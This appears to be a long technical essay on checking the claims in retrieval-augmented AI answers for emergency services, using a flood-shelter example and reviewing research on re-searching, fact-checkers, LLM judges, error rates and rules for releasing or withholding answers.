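| The shelter is open | What is the status of the Northfield School shelter on 14 March? | Shelter list, 5.30 p.m.: open |
| It accepts pets | Which animals can stay at the Northfield School shelter? | Pet policy: dogs and cats, if the owner brings a lead or carrier |
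| Mill Bridge is the way there | What is the status of Mill Bridge on 14 March? | Roads notice, 4.40 p.m.: Mill Bridge closed until further notice |

The first passages could not have shown the closure, because all of them were older than the notice. A search using the user's question was also unlikely to find the notice, because it mentions neither shelters nor dogs. The second search found it by using the name of the bridge, which came from the draft.

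Deleting the bridge from the answer would leave the user without a route, so the system has to search again for an open road from Riverside to the school. It also has to recheck anything that depended on the bridge, such as the claim that the school is a ten-minute walk away. RARR did not recheck dependent claims. In one case it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

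A true claim can fail the check because the search query was poor. *RH-RAG* (2026) describes a system for long documents that rewrites each unsupported or contradicted claim as a new query, fetches more passages and has a model revise the text, for up to three rounds. It accepts a section once the evidence supports 80% of the claims. The shelter draft would fail that test because the evidence supports only two of its three claims. If the draft had also given the school's correct address and phone number, the evidence would support four of its five claims, and the system would accept the answer with the closed bridge still in it.

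### Search for what the draft left out

The second pass should also search with the user's own question, because steps and facts missing from the draft never become claims. In the example, the words "Riverside" and "tonight" bring up an evacuation order from 5.15 p.m. that requires everyone in the district to leave by 7. The draft had no deadline, so none of its three claims would have led to the order. The draft also left out a useful fact from the pet policy, that pets need a lead or carrier.

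The system then has to notice that these facts are missing. Simply asking a model what the answer lacks is unreliable. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could spot text removed from a document, and they did poorly, especially when little was missing. In August 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reported that the problem persisted in checks of AI-written notes of medical consultations. The best of eight ways of having a model judge the whole note caught 8.3% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete ones.

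Turning the sources into a list of facts and checking the answer for each one works better. With a carefully set threshold, a list raised the detection rate for omissions to 20.9% and falsely flagged 10.0% of complete notes. The best method in the study caught a little over a third of omissions. Even that rate is far too low to assume that an answer is complete because it passed the check.

The list also has to be short. A simple version drew up about 62 facts per consultation that no real note would include, and it flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) deals with this by turning the retrieved passages into statements and weighting each by its relevance and importance. An emergency service could do some of this in advance. For a shelter question, staff might decide that every answer needs the opening status, a passable route, any deadline and the conditions of entry.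 The system would then search for each.

*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) offers the best evidence that a completeness check is worth adding. Chong tested every combination of four features in a RAG system, using two models and 24 questions about five long public documents. The completeness check helped most. Answers averaged 4.31 out of 5 with the check alone and 4.11 with the other three features combined, all of which change how the system finds or expands its source text. Language models scored the answers, and the test did not involve splitting answers into claims.

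Scores that measure only the share of claims that are supported don't penalize omissions, so an answer can score higher by including fewer claims. Chain-of-Verification raised the score on biographies from 55.9 to 71.4, but the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3.

### When the second search repeats the first one's mistake

In the small ambulance-service test in the first section, the top ten passages contained nothing relevant for 22% of questions. Suppose a second search also fails 22% of the time. If its failures were unrelated to those of the first, both would fail on about 5% of questions (0.22 × 0.22). If it used almost the same words on the same index with the same ranking, both would fail on nearly the same 22%. Real systems fall between these two rates, and the designer's choice of wording, index and ranking affects where.

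The shelter example needed both a new query and newer documents. If the second pass had used only the morning index, even a perfect query about Mill Bridge would have returned last year's route sheet, and the check would have confirmed the error. A different ranking method can also help, because a search by meaning may fail to distinguish one bridge from another, while a keyword search matches the exact name.

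Repeated searching does not guarantee any of this. Mishra and colleagues warn that a system can keep refining its query and getting the same unhelpful documents. They also describe systems that attach irrelevant evidence to a claim because the format requires a citation. As a simple precaution, the system should compare the new passages with the old ones. If it finds nothing new, it should stop and treat the claim as unresolved.

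MoRA-RAG, the disaster-report assistant in *Knowledge-Grounded Agentic Large Language Models for Multi-Hazard Understanding from Reconnaissance Reports*, gives some idea of which changes help most. It repeats its searches before it writes an answer, but it also has to deal with a first search that found too little. It starts with separate databases for floods, earthquakes and other hazards, then tries the web, and rewrites the question only if neither finds enough.

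The researchers added each part separately to a plain RAG system that used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 83.60% |
| With separate hazard databases | 84.65% |
| With web search | 89.46% |
| With rewritten questions | 91.23% |
| With all three | 94.53% |

Rewriting the question helped most, followed by adding a new source. Reorganising the existing documents made little difference. Both useful changes added time, and rewriting alone raised the average time from about 4 seconds to more than 18.

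The order may not hold in a live emergency. GPT-5 nano wrote the 5,776 test questions from the same reports that the system searches, so nearly every answer was in the corpus and a better-worded search could find it. When the missing fact is only an hour old, a new source should matter more than better wording. The questions were also true/false or multiple choice, which is much easier than writing directions for someone in a flood. With the smallest model, Gemma3 1B, the full loop gave worse results than plain RAG, which is a concern for systems that have to run on a phone. If five rounds find nothing, MoRA-RAG answers from memory, which an emergency service should never allow.

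### A new source with the same question

Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, tested a system that changes its source but not its query. It works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, answers from memory. It splits the answer into claims and scores its own confidence in them. If the score reaches a threshold (70, for example) and the claims fit the terms of the question, the user gets this answer without any search.
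2. Otherwise, the system identifies the subject and searches a set of trusted sites with the user's question.
3. A model discards the documents that don't bear on the question.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents, splits it into claims and scores how well those documents support them. If the score reaches the threshold, the user gets this answer.
5. If not, the system repeats steps 2 to 4 with a general web search. If that fails too, it apologises and gives no answer.

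The system splits answers into claims twice but never searches for a claim. It does a same-passage check, comparing the new answer with the passages that produced it. In the shelter example, it would have searched for somewhere to go with a dog, first on official sites and then on the open web, and might never have looked up the bridge.

The team tested the system on 650 questions from five public benchmarks. For each question, a larger model, Gemma3 27B, compared the system's answer with the one Llama gave from memory.

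| Benchmark | Subject | Valid questions | System better / tie / Llama alone better | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA v2 | who held a post between given dates | 86 | 72 / 10 / 4 | 83.7% |
| MMLU Global Facts | precise statistics | 50 | 39 / 8 / 3 | 78.0% |
| FreshQA v2 | current events, false premises | 150 | 97 / 37 / 16 | 64.7% |
| TruthfulQA | common myths | 150 | 82 / 56 / 12 | 54.7% |
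| HaluEval General | general knowledge | 150 | 75 / 45 / 30 | 50.0% |
| All | | 586 | 365 / 156 / 65 | 62.3% |

The gains were largest where a small model was least likely to know the answer, which is encouraging for local emergency facts. But they aren't evidence that the checking step helps, because Llama had no documents in the comparison and any competent search would have given the system a large advantage. A fair test would have compared the system with the same searches run without the claim check.

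The table leaves out 64 TimeQA questions because the team had used up its quota with the search provider and the system produced nothing. If those questions count, the system won 72 of 150, or 48%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of answer quality, but an emergency system could run into the same limit, because thousands of people ask at once during a disaster and a second pass multiplies the searches for each of them.

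About 14 of the system's 65 losses involved a false premise in the question. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, the system found reports of his 2022 victory and confirmed a second title he had not won. The documents were accurate and on the right subject, but no step in the procedure checked the question's premise. Haque and colleagues suggest a separate check for false premises before the search begins.

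People in an emergency will often ask questions that assume something false, because rumours travel fast. For example, someone may ask which entrance to use at the library shelter when the library never opened as a shelter. Sources could support every word of an answer that gives the library's usual entrance. The system should therefore split the question into claims as well as the answer, and search for whether the library is a shelter.

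## Judge whether the sources support each claim

After the second search finds a passage for each claim, a checker must decide whether the passage supports the claim. This looks easy in the flood example, since "Mill Bridge closed until further notice" plainly rules out a route over Mill Bridge. Software can make this decision in several ways, each with its own typical mistake.

| Checker | What it reads | What it returns | Typical mistake |
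|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Numbers, times, doses and place names in both texts | Match or mismatch | Passes a number that the source uses for something else |
| Text similarity | The wording or general meaning of both texts | A score | Passes a claim that drops the word "not" |
| Entailment model | One passage and one claim | Follows, contradicts or unrelated | Misses support spread over several sentences |
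| Small trained fact-checker | A document and a claim | A probability of support | Fails on documents unlike its training data |
| Large model as judge | The claim, the question, many passages and written instructions | A verdict, often with reasons and a quotation | Repeats an error made by a similar model |

### Exact rules for numbers and names

A number rule checks whether each figure in the claim appears in the passage. If the draft gives 9 p.m. as the deadline for leaving Riverside and the evacuation order gives 7 p.m., the rule flags the claim, and anyone can see why. The software first has to convert the figures in both texts to the same format so that "7 p.m." matches "19:00". Rules for doses, dates and place names work the same way.

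These rules can't check what a number refers to. If a guideline says to cool a burn for 20 minutes, a simple rule would also pass the claim that the dressing can come off after 20 minutes.

Number rules also raise false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checker sold by their company that applies a number rule after several models have judged the claim. Over 29,320 test claims, the rule rejected 29 unsupported claims and 107 supported ones. The models had probably caught the easier errors already, but with this many false alarms, a mismatch is better treated as a reason to check the claim again than as grounds to reject it. I would make an exception for phone numbers and drug doses, where almost any real difference matters.

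### Why similar wording is not support

The system in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, from December 2025, uses similarity to correct citations, in the same-passage check described earlier. Its sources are news stories and aid agencies' reports about a crisis, and it scores each retrieved passage against the claim:

score = 0.8 × word overlap + 0.2 × closeness to the question

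Word overlap is the number of distinct words the claim and the passage share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The other part of the score compares the passage's meaning with the question's, not the claim's. The software cites the highest-scoring passage if its score is above a threshold.

In an invented example, the claim is "Mill Bridge is open to traffic". The passage "Mill Bridge is not open to traffic" contradicts it, but the two share six of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.86. "Police have reopened Mill Bridge" supports the claim but shares two of nine, an overlap of 0.22. Even if the supporting passage got the top score for closeness to the question and the contradicting passage got zero, the contradicting passage would score higher overall, 0.69 to 0.38. A changed number is also hard to spot this way, because "Leave Riverside by 9 p.m." and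 "Leave Riverside by 7 p.m." have an overlap of 0.67.

Reviewers checked 983 claims from the system's reports on 13 crises. The cited passages fully supported 76.4% of the claims and partly supported another 5.9%. These add up to 82.3%, but the paper's text gives the total as 86.6%. With either total, more than one claim in eight had no support from its citation. The study did not compare the citations before and after the matching step, so it is unclear how much the step helped.

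Comparing meaning instead of words does not solve the problem. Some of the evidence comes from RAGTruth, a 2024 collection that has become a standard test for checkers. It contains about 18,000 answers in which people marked the unsupported words, according to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote the answers while answering questions, summarising news and turning data into text. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists RAGTruth's four types of error: obvious and subtle conflicts with the source, and obvious and subtle additions to it. Each answer comes with its source text, so RAGTruth tests how well a checker judges answers against a source, but not how well it finds sources.

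Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, built a checker that combined two similarity scores with an entailment score, and set its threshold to catch about 95% of faulty answers. On artificial errors, made by swapping in the answer to a different question, the checker raised no false alarms, but on 300 RAGTruth examples it flagged 88% of the good answers as faulty. A subtly wrong answer has the right topic and vocabulary, so it scores close to a correct one.

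### Entailment models and small fact-checkers

An entailment model should handle "not" better, because it is trained on pairs of sentences that agree, conflict or are unrelated. Some of these models are small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. However, many were trained on short texts, and the support for a real claim is often spread across several sentences of a longer document.

*MiniCheck* (2024) trained a small model to check claims that need evidence from several sentences. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and other versions that each left out one sentence and so no longer supported the claim. A model trained on these documents has to check every fact and combine sentences, and can't rely on matching words.

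The test measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%, and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. An older entailment model with 11 billion parameters scored 61.0%. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Splitting sentences into separate facts before checking them raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 points. This supports the advice to split sentences only as far as the search requires.

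Progress on this measure has been slow since then. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scores 77.4% on an enlarged version of the benchmark and 84.0% on its RAGTruth part, according to *HalluGuard* (2025). *ThinknCheck* (2026) reached 78.1% with a model of just 1 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Without the reasoning, it scored 57.5%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson's system had the highest published average, 79.5%, which was within the margin of error of the best single model's score.

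Small checkers can do much worse on unfamiliar material. In the *ThinknCheck* tests, the larger MiniCheck scored 50.0% on scientific claims, no better than guessing. In *FISCAL* (2025), MiniCheck's plain accuracy on one set of financial claims was 69.2%, and it rose to 75.6% after extra training on artificial financial examples. An emergency service would have to test a checker on its own shelter lists and procedures before relying on a benchmark score.

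### Large models as judges

A large model can read many passages together and quote the one that shows whether a claim is supported. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model in two rounds. The model first compares each claim with stretches of 25 sentences, which overlap by ten sentences so that related sentences are less likely to be separated. It then checks the claim again against the whole text.

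Their worked example is the claim that new users who have verified their identity can extend a free trial once, by seven days. The support is spread across three sentences, which cover who qualifies, which plan qualifies and how long the extension lasts. The first round finds no support because no single passage contains all three sentences, and the second round puts them together. On 408 answers, the second round raised the share of faulty answers caught from 65.5% to 71.8%, with hardly any loss of precision.

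The model labels each claim as supported by, contradicted by or absent from the sources. This distinction is useful in an emergency because the system must remove a route that the sources contradict at once, while a route that no source mentions may only need another search. But the model is less reliable at assigning these labels than at detecting that something is wrong. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the system recognised only 41% of the answers that contradicted their source.

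Judges also do worse with long sources. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers, some with sources of tens of thousands of characters. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge, F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) fell from 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000. For a smaller checker they trained for the task, it fell from 0.73 to 0.50. It is therefore better to give the checker a few short passages than a whole emergency plan, as long as the search has found the right ones.

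### What current checkers catch

In the next table, precision is the share of a checker's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real errors it catches. One set of figures comes from *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked claims from answers that another detector had already flagged.

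| Checker | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commercial models used singly (Hobbs and Hinson) | RAGTruth claims | 48% | 79% and 83% |
| GauntletScore, which combines three models (Hobbs and Hinson) | RAGTruth claims | 34% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B (Mulakkayala and colleagues) | Claims from flagged RAGTruth answers | 40% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Chen and colleagues) | RAGTruth question answers | 48% | 86% |
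| Small trained checker (Chen and colleagues) | RAGTruth question answers | 64% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Chen and colleagues) | TRIVIA+ answers | 60% | 82% |
| LettuceDetect, a small trained checker (Yu and colleagues) | Relabelled RAGTruth answers | 91% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini, claim by claim (Yu and colleagues) | Relabelled RAGTruth answers | 78% | 92% |

(The precision figures in the first two rows follow from the published error rates and claim counts.)

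Several of these judges are old, and replacing them with newer models does not automatically remove the problem. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, recall rose from 92% to 99%, but precision fell from 78% to 66%. Hobbs and Hinson ran a general-purpose frontier model on a sample of claims from all 11 datasets in their benchmark. It accepted 79.7% of the supported claims and rejected 79.5% of the unsupported ones.

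Precision depends heavily on how often the writing model makes unsupported claims. Only about 8% of the RAGTruth claims in Hobbs and Hinson's test were unsupported. The first commercial model wrongly flagged 7.3% of the supported claims, but there were so many supported claims that more than half of its flags were wrong. If only 2% of a better writing model's claims were unsupported, fewer than one flag in five would be right at the same error rates.

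Some of the false alarms are probably real errors that the original reviewers missed. When other researchers relabelled 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled the full test set, and the last two rows of the table use their version. They used a language model to pick out the labels it disagreed with, and two of the authors reviewed those cases. This method may favour checkers that also use a language model. Their system's recall was 92% on the full relabelled set but 72% on the 408 answers, which two annotators had reviewed independently.

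### Small error rates add up

A strict system flags an answer if any of its claims fails. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 3% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent. The system then wrongly flags about 14% of answers with five supported claims (1 − 0.97⁵) and 26% of those with ten. The probability of wrongly flagging an answer with *n* supported claims is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the false-alarm rate per claim.

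| False alarms per supported claim | Correct five-claim answers flagged | Correct ten-claim answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (assumed) | 14% | 26% |
| 7.3% (one commercial model on RAGTruth) | 32% | 53% |
| 15.1% (GauntletScore on RAGTruth) | 56% | 81% |

Real mistakes are not independent. One badly written passage can cause several false alarms in the same answer, so the same number of false alarms affects fewer answers. Results from Mulakkayala and colleagues show roughly how large the difference is. Their checker wrongly flagged 27% of the claims that human reviewers had not marked, and the answers averaged almost nine claims. If the mistakes had been independent, they would have affected about 93% of the answers that reviewers had marked as clean. The system edited 83.5% of them.

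That rate is still very high. These 176 clean answers were unusual because another detector had already wrongly flagged all of them, and some may contain errors that the reviewers missed. Even so, the result shows that a checker that ranks claims fairly well can still change most of the good answers it checks.

An answer with several errors is easier to catch than an answer with one. If a checker misses 21% of unsupported claims, it will miss both of two such claims only 4% of the time, again assuming independence. It will miss a single wrong claim, such as the route over Mill Bridge, 21% of the time. An emergency service should count errors both per claim and per answer, because the error rate per claim can look excellent even when too many answers contain an error for the service to be usable.

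### When a small model checks its own first aid

The most relevant test of a self-check used HandsOnAid, the offline first-aid assistant introduced earlier. In November 2026, Salvi and colleagues compared seven versions of it, all based on Gemma 2B. The fine-tuned versions had further training on 4,441 first-aid questions and answers. The 4-bit versions store the model's numbers less precisely than the 8-bit versions.

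| Version | Mean score out of 5 | Answers flagged as dangerous by at least one judge / by all four |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 4-bit | 1.26 | 16 / 6 |
| Fine-tuned, 4-bit | 2.34 | 9 / 4 |
| Fine-tuned, 8-bit | 2.32 | 11 / 4 |
| Fine-tuned, with a retry after short answers | 2.36 | 8 / 5 |
| Fine-tuned, with a safety gate | 2.32 | 9 / 2 |
| Fine-tuned, with a retrieved training example | 2.51 | 8 / 4 |
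| Original model, with a retrieved training example | 1.39 | 19 / 6 |

Each version answered 41 questions, and a medical professional had reviewed the reference answers. Four large models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3) then scored the answers without being shown which version had written them. An answer could get full marks only if it gave a complete procedure that a layperson could follow alone. An answer with any of twelve listed dangers scored 0 or 1.

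To test the judges, the researchers mixed in 45 control answers. For each of 13 questions, they added the reference answer, a reply that only said to call the emergency services, and a fluent but useless reply. The other six controls each contained a dangerous instruction. All four judges scored every control within the expected range and caught all six dangerous instructions, but these covered only five of the twelve types of danger. The judges agreed less closely on the real answers, where any two gave exactly the same score 53–64% of the time. The medical professional also scored 40 answers, and the averages were similar to the judges', but none of those answers came from the version with the safety gate.

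The safety gate, in which the model checked its own answer, changed the mean score by −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.09. The gated version did better on 12 questions and worse on 14, and tied on the other 15.

The mean score could hardly have shown a large benefit, because the gate's fixed message could score at most 2. Replacing dangerous advice gained two points at best, and replacing a good answer by mistake could lose as much or more. The number of answers that all four judges considered dangerous fell from four to two, which is more relevant than the mean score but too small a change to be conclusive. Salvi and colleagues don't report how many answers the gate replaced, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

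The question about the bleeding forearm shows a different weakness, a gap in the gate's rules. The fine-tuned model advised pressing for another 10 to 20 minutes and then repeating the process. All four judges flagged the missing tourniquet. The rules covered removing a tourniquet but not failing to apply one when pressure had clearly failed, so the checking model could have followed them perfectly and still passed this answer.

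The model's training data would not have helped much. Only five of the 4,441 training answers mentioned a tourniquet, and none gave the distance above the wound at which to place it. The versions with retrieval searched the same data, but the researchers had switched retrieval off for this topic because of the gaps in that data.

A separate checker given the reference guideline would have had a much better chance of catching the error. The claim "apply additional pressure for 10–20 minutes" conflicts with the instruction to apply a tourniquet after ten minutes of failed pressure. HandsOnAid did not test such a checker. The result is good evidence against asking a 2-billion-parameter model to review its own answers using a short list of rules, but we can infer little from it about a strong second model given new evidence.

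### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

A second opinion is less useful if it comes from the same model. Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much less. They used a large model to label the TRIVIA+ answers, and it was right 74.9% of the time when compared with human labels. They don't name the model there, but its score and instructions match those of their Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge.

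They then gave the judge three worked examples and ran it again. The new version agreed with the first version's labels 93.0% of the time but with the human labels only 73.8% of the time. If the two versions' mistakes had been unrelated, their labels would have matched on about 62% of the answers. The published figures imply that the new version repeated nearly nine in ten of the first version's mistakes, so changing the prompt hardly made it an independent check.

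The smaller trained checker, based on a different model, was about as accurate, at 72.7%. It repeated only about four in ten of those mistakes. This is the better partner for a second opinion, even though neither is more reliable alone. (The comparison is between two judges, not between a writer and its checker, and it comes from a single dataset.)

GauntletScore uses models from different providers for this reason, and it counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. Its two faster models were both confident that a claim was supported for only a fifth of the claims, but they were right about 98.7% of those. The rest needed the slower third model, so using independent models adds cost and delay.

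The same problem can make a weak checker look good in a test. Mulakkayala and colleagues deleted the claims that the Qwen checker rejected. The share of answers with unsupported content fell by 39 percentage points according to a Qwen judge, 26 points according to a Llama judge and 4 points according to a Gemma judge. The Gemma judge flagged almost everything, which explains part of the gap. Even so, a service should not let one model family write, check and grade its answers. Salvi and colleagues left Gemini out of their panel of judges because Google makes both Gemini and Gemma.

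Models from different companies can make the same mistake if they were trained on similar texts. In the HandsOnAid training data, 41 answers mention abdominal thrusts for choking and only one mentions chest thrusts, but the Australian and New Zealand guideline calls for back blows followed by chest thrusts. A checker from any company might approve abdominal thrusts if it relied on its training instead of the guideline.

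The instructions should require the checker to judge each claim only from the source passages and to quote the words that support or contradict it. Software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source. If the checker can't provide a quotation, the claim remains unsupported, however plausible it sounds.

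## Decide which answers to release, flag or withhold

Once the checker has judged each claim, the system has to act on the verdicts while the user waits. In the flood example, the sources support two claims and contradict the third, that people in Riverside can reach the school by Mill Bridge. The system has six options.

| Action | What the user in Riverside gets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release the draft | The whole answer, with the closed bridge | The error reaches the user |
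| Remove the failed claim | The shelter and the pet policy, with no route | The rest may be useless or misleading |
| Rewrite and recheck | A new answer with an open road | New errors and a longer wait |
| Send it to a person | An answer from a county operator | A queue, and the operator may miss the error too |
| Show the source | The shelter list and the roads notice, unchanged | The user has to work out the answer |
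| Give a fixed safe message | "Call the county flood line for a safe route" | Too general to act on |

The system can combine these options. It could rewrite the draft with another route and, if it finds no open road, release the shelter details with the roads notice and the flood line's phone number. A rewritten answer needs its own full check because the new route adds claims. Each round of rewriting and checking adds delay. Fixed messages work best if staff write one for each topic, since a single message like HandsOnAid's can't help someone with a bleeding forearm.

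### Removing claims can leave nothing

The system should remove a failed claim only if the rest of the answer is still safe and makes sense without it. Removing the claim lets the user keep everything that passed, but if the claim is a warning, such as "don't use the lift", the shortened answer can be more dangerous than the draft.

A strict filter can also remove most of an answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes conformal factuality, a method that scores each claim and removes those below a cut-off. Developers use a separate set of examples to set the cut-off so that a chosen share of answers, such as 95%, should contain no unsupported claims. However, an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims.

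*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that need facts from more than one document.

| Target | Questions that still got an answer | Claims kept | Remaining answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 76.6% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 88.5% |

The same problem occurred with a newer model. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered every question in one benchmark before filtering, and 65.3% of its answers were fully supported. Filtering with a 95% target raised full support to 89.1% of the remaining answers, but only 17.2% of questions still got one. Multiplying these figures shows that filtering reduced the share of all questions that got an answer with an unsupported claim from 35% to 2%, but also reduced the share that got a fully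 supported answer from 65% to 15%.

### When withholding does less harm

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *H* the harm if the user gets a wrong answer, and *W* the harm of withholding. Releasing the answer causes an average harm of *pH*. Withholding it causes harm *W*, whether or not the answer was right. The system should therefore withhold the answer when *pH* is greater than *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W*/*H*.

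*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the rule's threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the estimate of *p* is accurate. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), for example, passing a ticket to a person costs 1 and an error costs 5, so the system should act alone only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. The scale used by do Rosario and colleagues to score commercial RAG products gives the same threshold.

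The threshold depends on the ratio of the two harms, so a more serious question doesn't always need a stricter check. The harms in the next table are invented, with 1 standing for the bother of a short phone call.

| Question | If the system withholds its answer | *W* | *H* | Withhold if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the shelter open? (dry afternoon) | The user phones the county | 1 | 20 | 5% |
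| When does the shelter open? (night, rising water) | The user phones and waits | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| How do I do chest compressions? | The app shows approved instructions at once | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| How do I do chest compressions? | The user gets nothing, and the emergency line is busy | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |

A resuscitation step needs the strictest check in the table if approved instructions can replace the draft. If nothing can replace it, the user may do nothing, which the table counts as half as bad as a wrong step. The rule would then release an answer that is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Services should avoid this by preparing a good fallback, because a strict threshold is justified only when withholding an answer does little harm.

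Estimating *p* is harder. The model's own confidence is a poor guide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and content moderation, and found that most overestimated their accuracy. Audits of past answers are better evidence. According to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a service needs about 3/*q* audited answers in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*. This is about 300 answers for the 1% threshold in the table and about 3,000 for the 0.1% threshold. Few services could audit 3,000 answers about chest compressions, so it is safer to show the approved text from the start.

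The model shouldn't set the threshold either. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, GPT-5-mini tended to act once accuracy reached about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. When they then told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as asking a person and gave it more room to reason, the share of its choices that followed the cost rule rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Ordinary software can apply the rule correctly every time because it requires only a single division.

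### What the check does to 10,000 answers

Suppose a service writes 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. Its check catches 80% of the wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Released | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Before the check, every answer had a 5% chance of being wrong. Afterwards, the chance is 1.2% for an answer that passes (100 of 8,650) and 30% for a flagged one (400 of 1,350). Under the cost rule, this difference should change what the system does only if a wrong answer does between about 3.4 and 86 times the harm of withholding an answer. Below that range, even flagged answers are worth releasing, and above it, even answers that pass are too risky to release.

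The next table shows the total harm, counting each withheld answer as 1.

| Harm of a wrong answer | Release everything | Withhold flagged answers | Withhold everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,650 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 3,350 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 11,350 | 10,000 |

A false-alarm rate of 10% per answer is optimistic. At the 32% rate estimated earlier for a commercial model checking answers with five claims, the service would flag 3,440 answers, and only 12% of them would be wrong.

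### A system that mostly declines to answer

A 2025 competition on questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses, shows how scoring affects the rule for releasing answers. A right answer earned 1 point, an answer with minor errors could earn half a point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came third in one of the tasks.

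One system writes two answers, one with retrieved passages and one without. It releases the answer based on the passages only if the two agree and a verification step gives a confidence score of at least 0.9. If the search found no useful passages, the score must be 1.0. The system answers "I don't know" to a question about current events if the search results are poor. The same vision model, Llama 3.2 11B, writes the answers and checks them.

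| Version | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 27.9% | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| With the agreement test | 4.8% | 0% | 95.2% |
| With the agreement test and the verification step | 14.4% | 2.9% | 82.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 104 questions, so the full system cut wrong answers from 65 to 3, but also right answers from 29 to 15. Under the competition's scoring, it earned 12 points, compared with 5 for the agreement test alone and −36 for plain RAG.

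A harsher penalty changes the ranking. If a wrong answer lost 4 points, the full system would score 3 and the agreement test alone would score 5. With a penalty above 5 points, a system that never answered would outscore the full system. On such a small test, one or two more errors would shift these break-even points considerably. An emergency service has to choose its own penalty before it can say which version is better. A system that leaves more than four in five questions unanswered also needs to offer something useful to the people who asked them.

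### Checking search-and-rescue advice against past cases

The most relevant test of a release rule in emergency work comes from *Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support* (Tan, Kurfess and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a check for a system in which several AI agents advise the coordinator of a search for a missing person. The check covers claims about the terrain where the person is likely to be and about their likely condition.

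This check looks up statistics instead of documents. Its tables draw on about 12,000 past cases and show what share of people in each category, such as hikers or people with dementia, were found in each terrain or condition. The tables also account for the circumstances where there are enough cases. A claim can pass because it is typical, even if it is wrong for this person.

The researchers built the tables from 80% of the cases and used the rest to create 100 scenarios with known outcomes. Each scenario produced two claims, and they repeated the test with five random seeds. They simulated the agents' outputs, so a real system's accuracy without a check may differ.

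| Method | Release rate | Released claims that were right | Right / wrong claims released, per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 51.6% | 52 / 48 |
| "Retrieval" | 70.7% | 63.0% | 45 / 26 |
| Lookup without the anomaly test | 54.5% | 65.3% | 36 / 19 |
| Full check | 46.3% | 71.0% | 33 / 13 |

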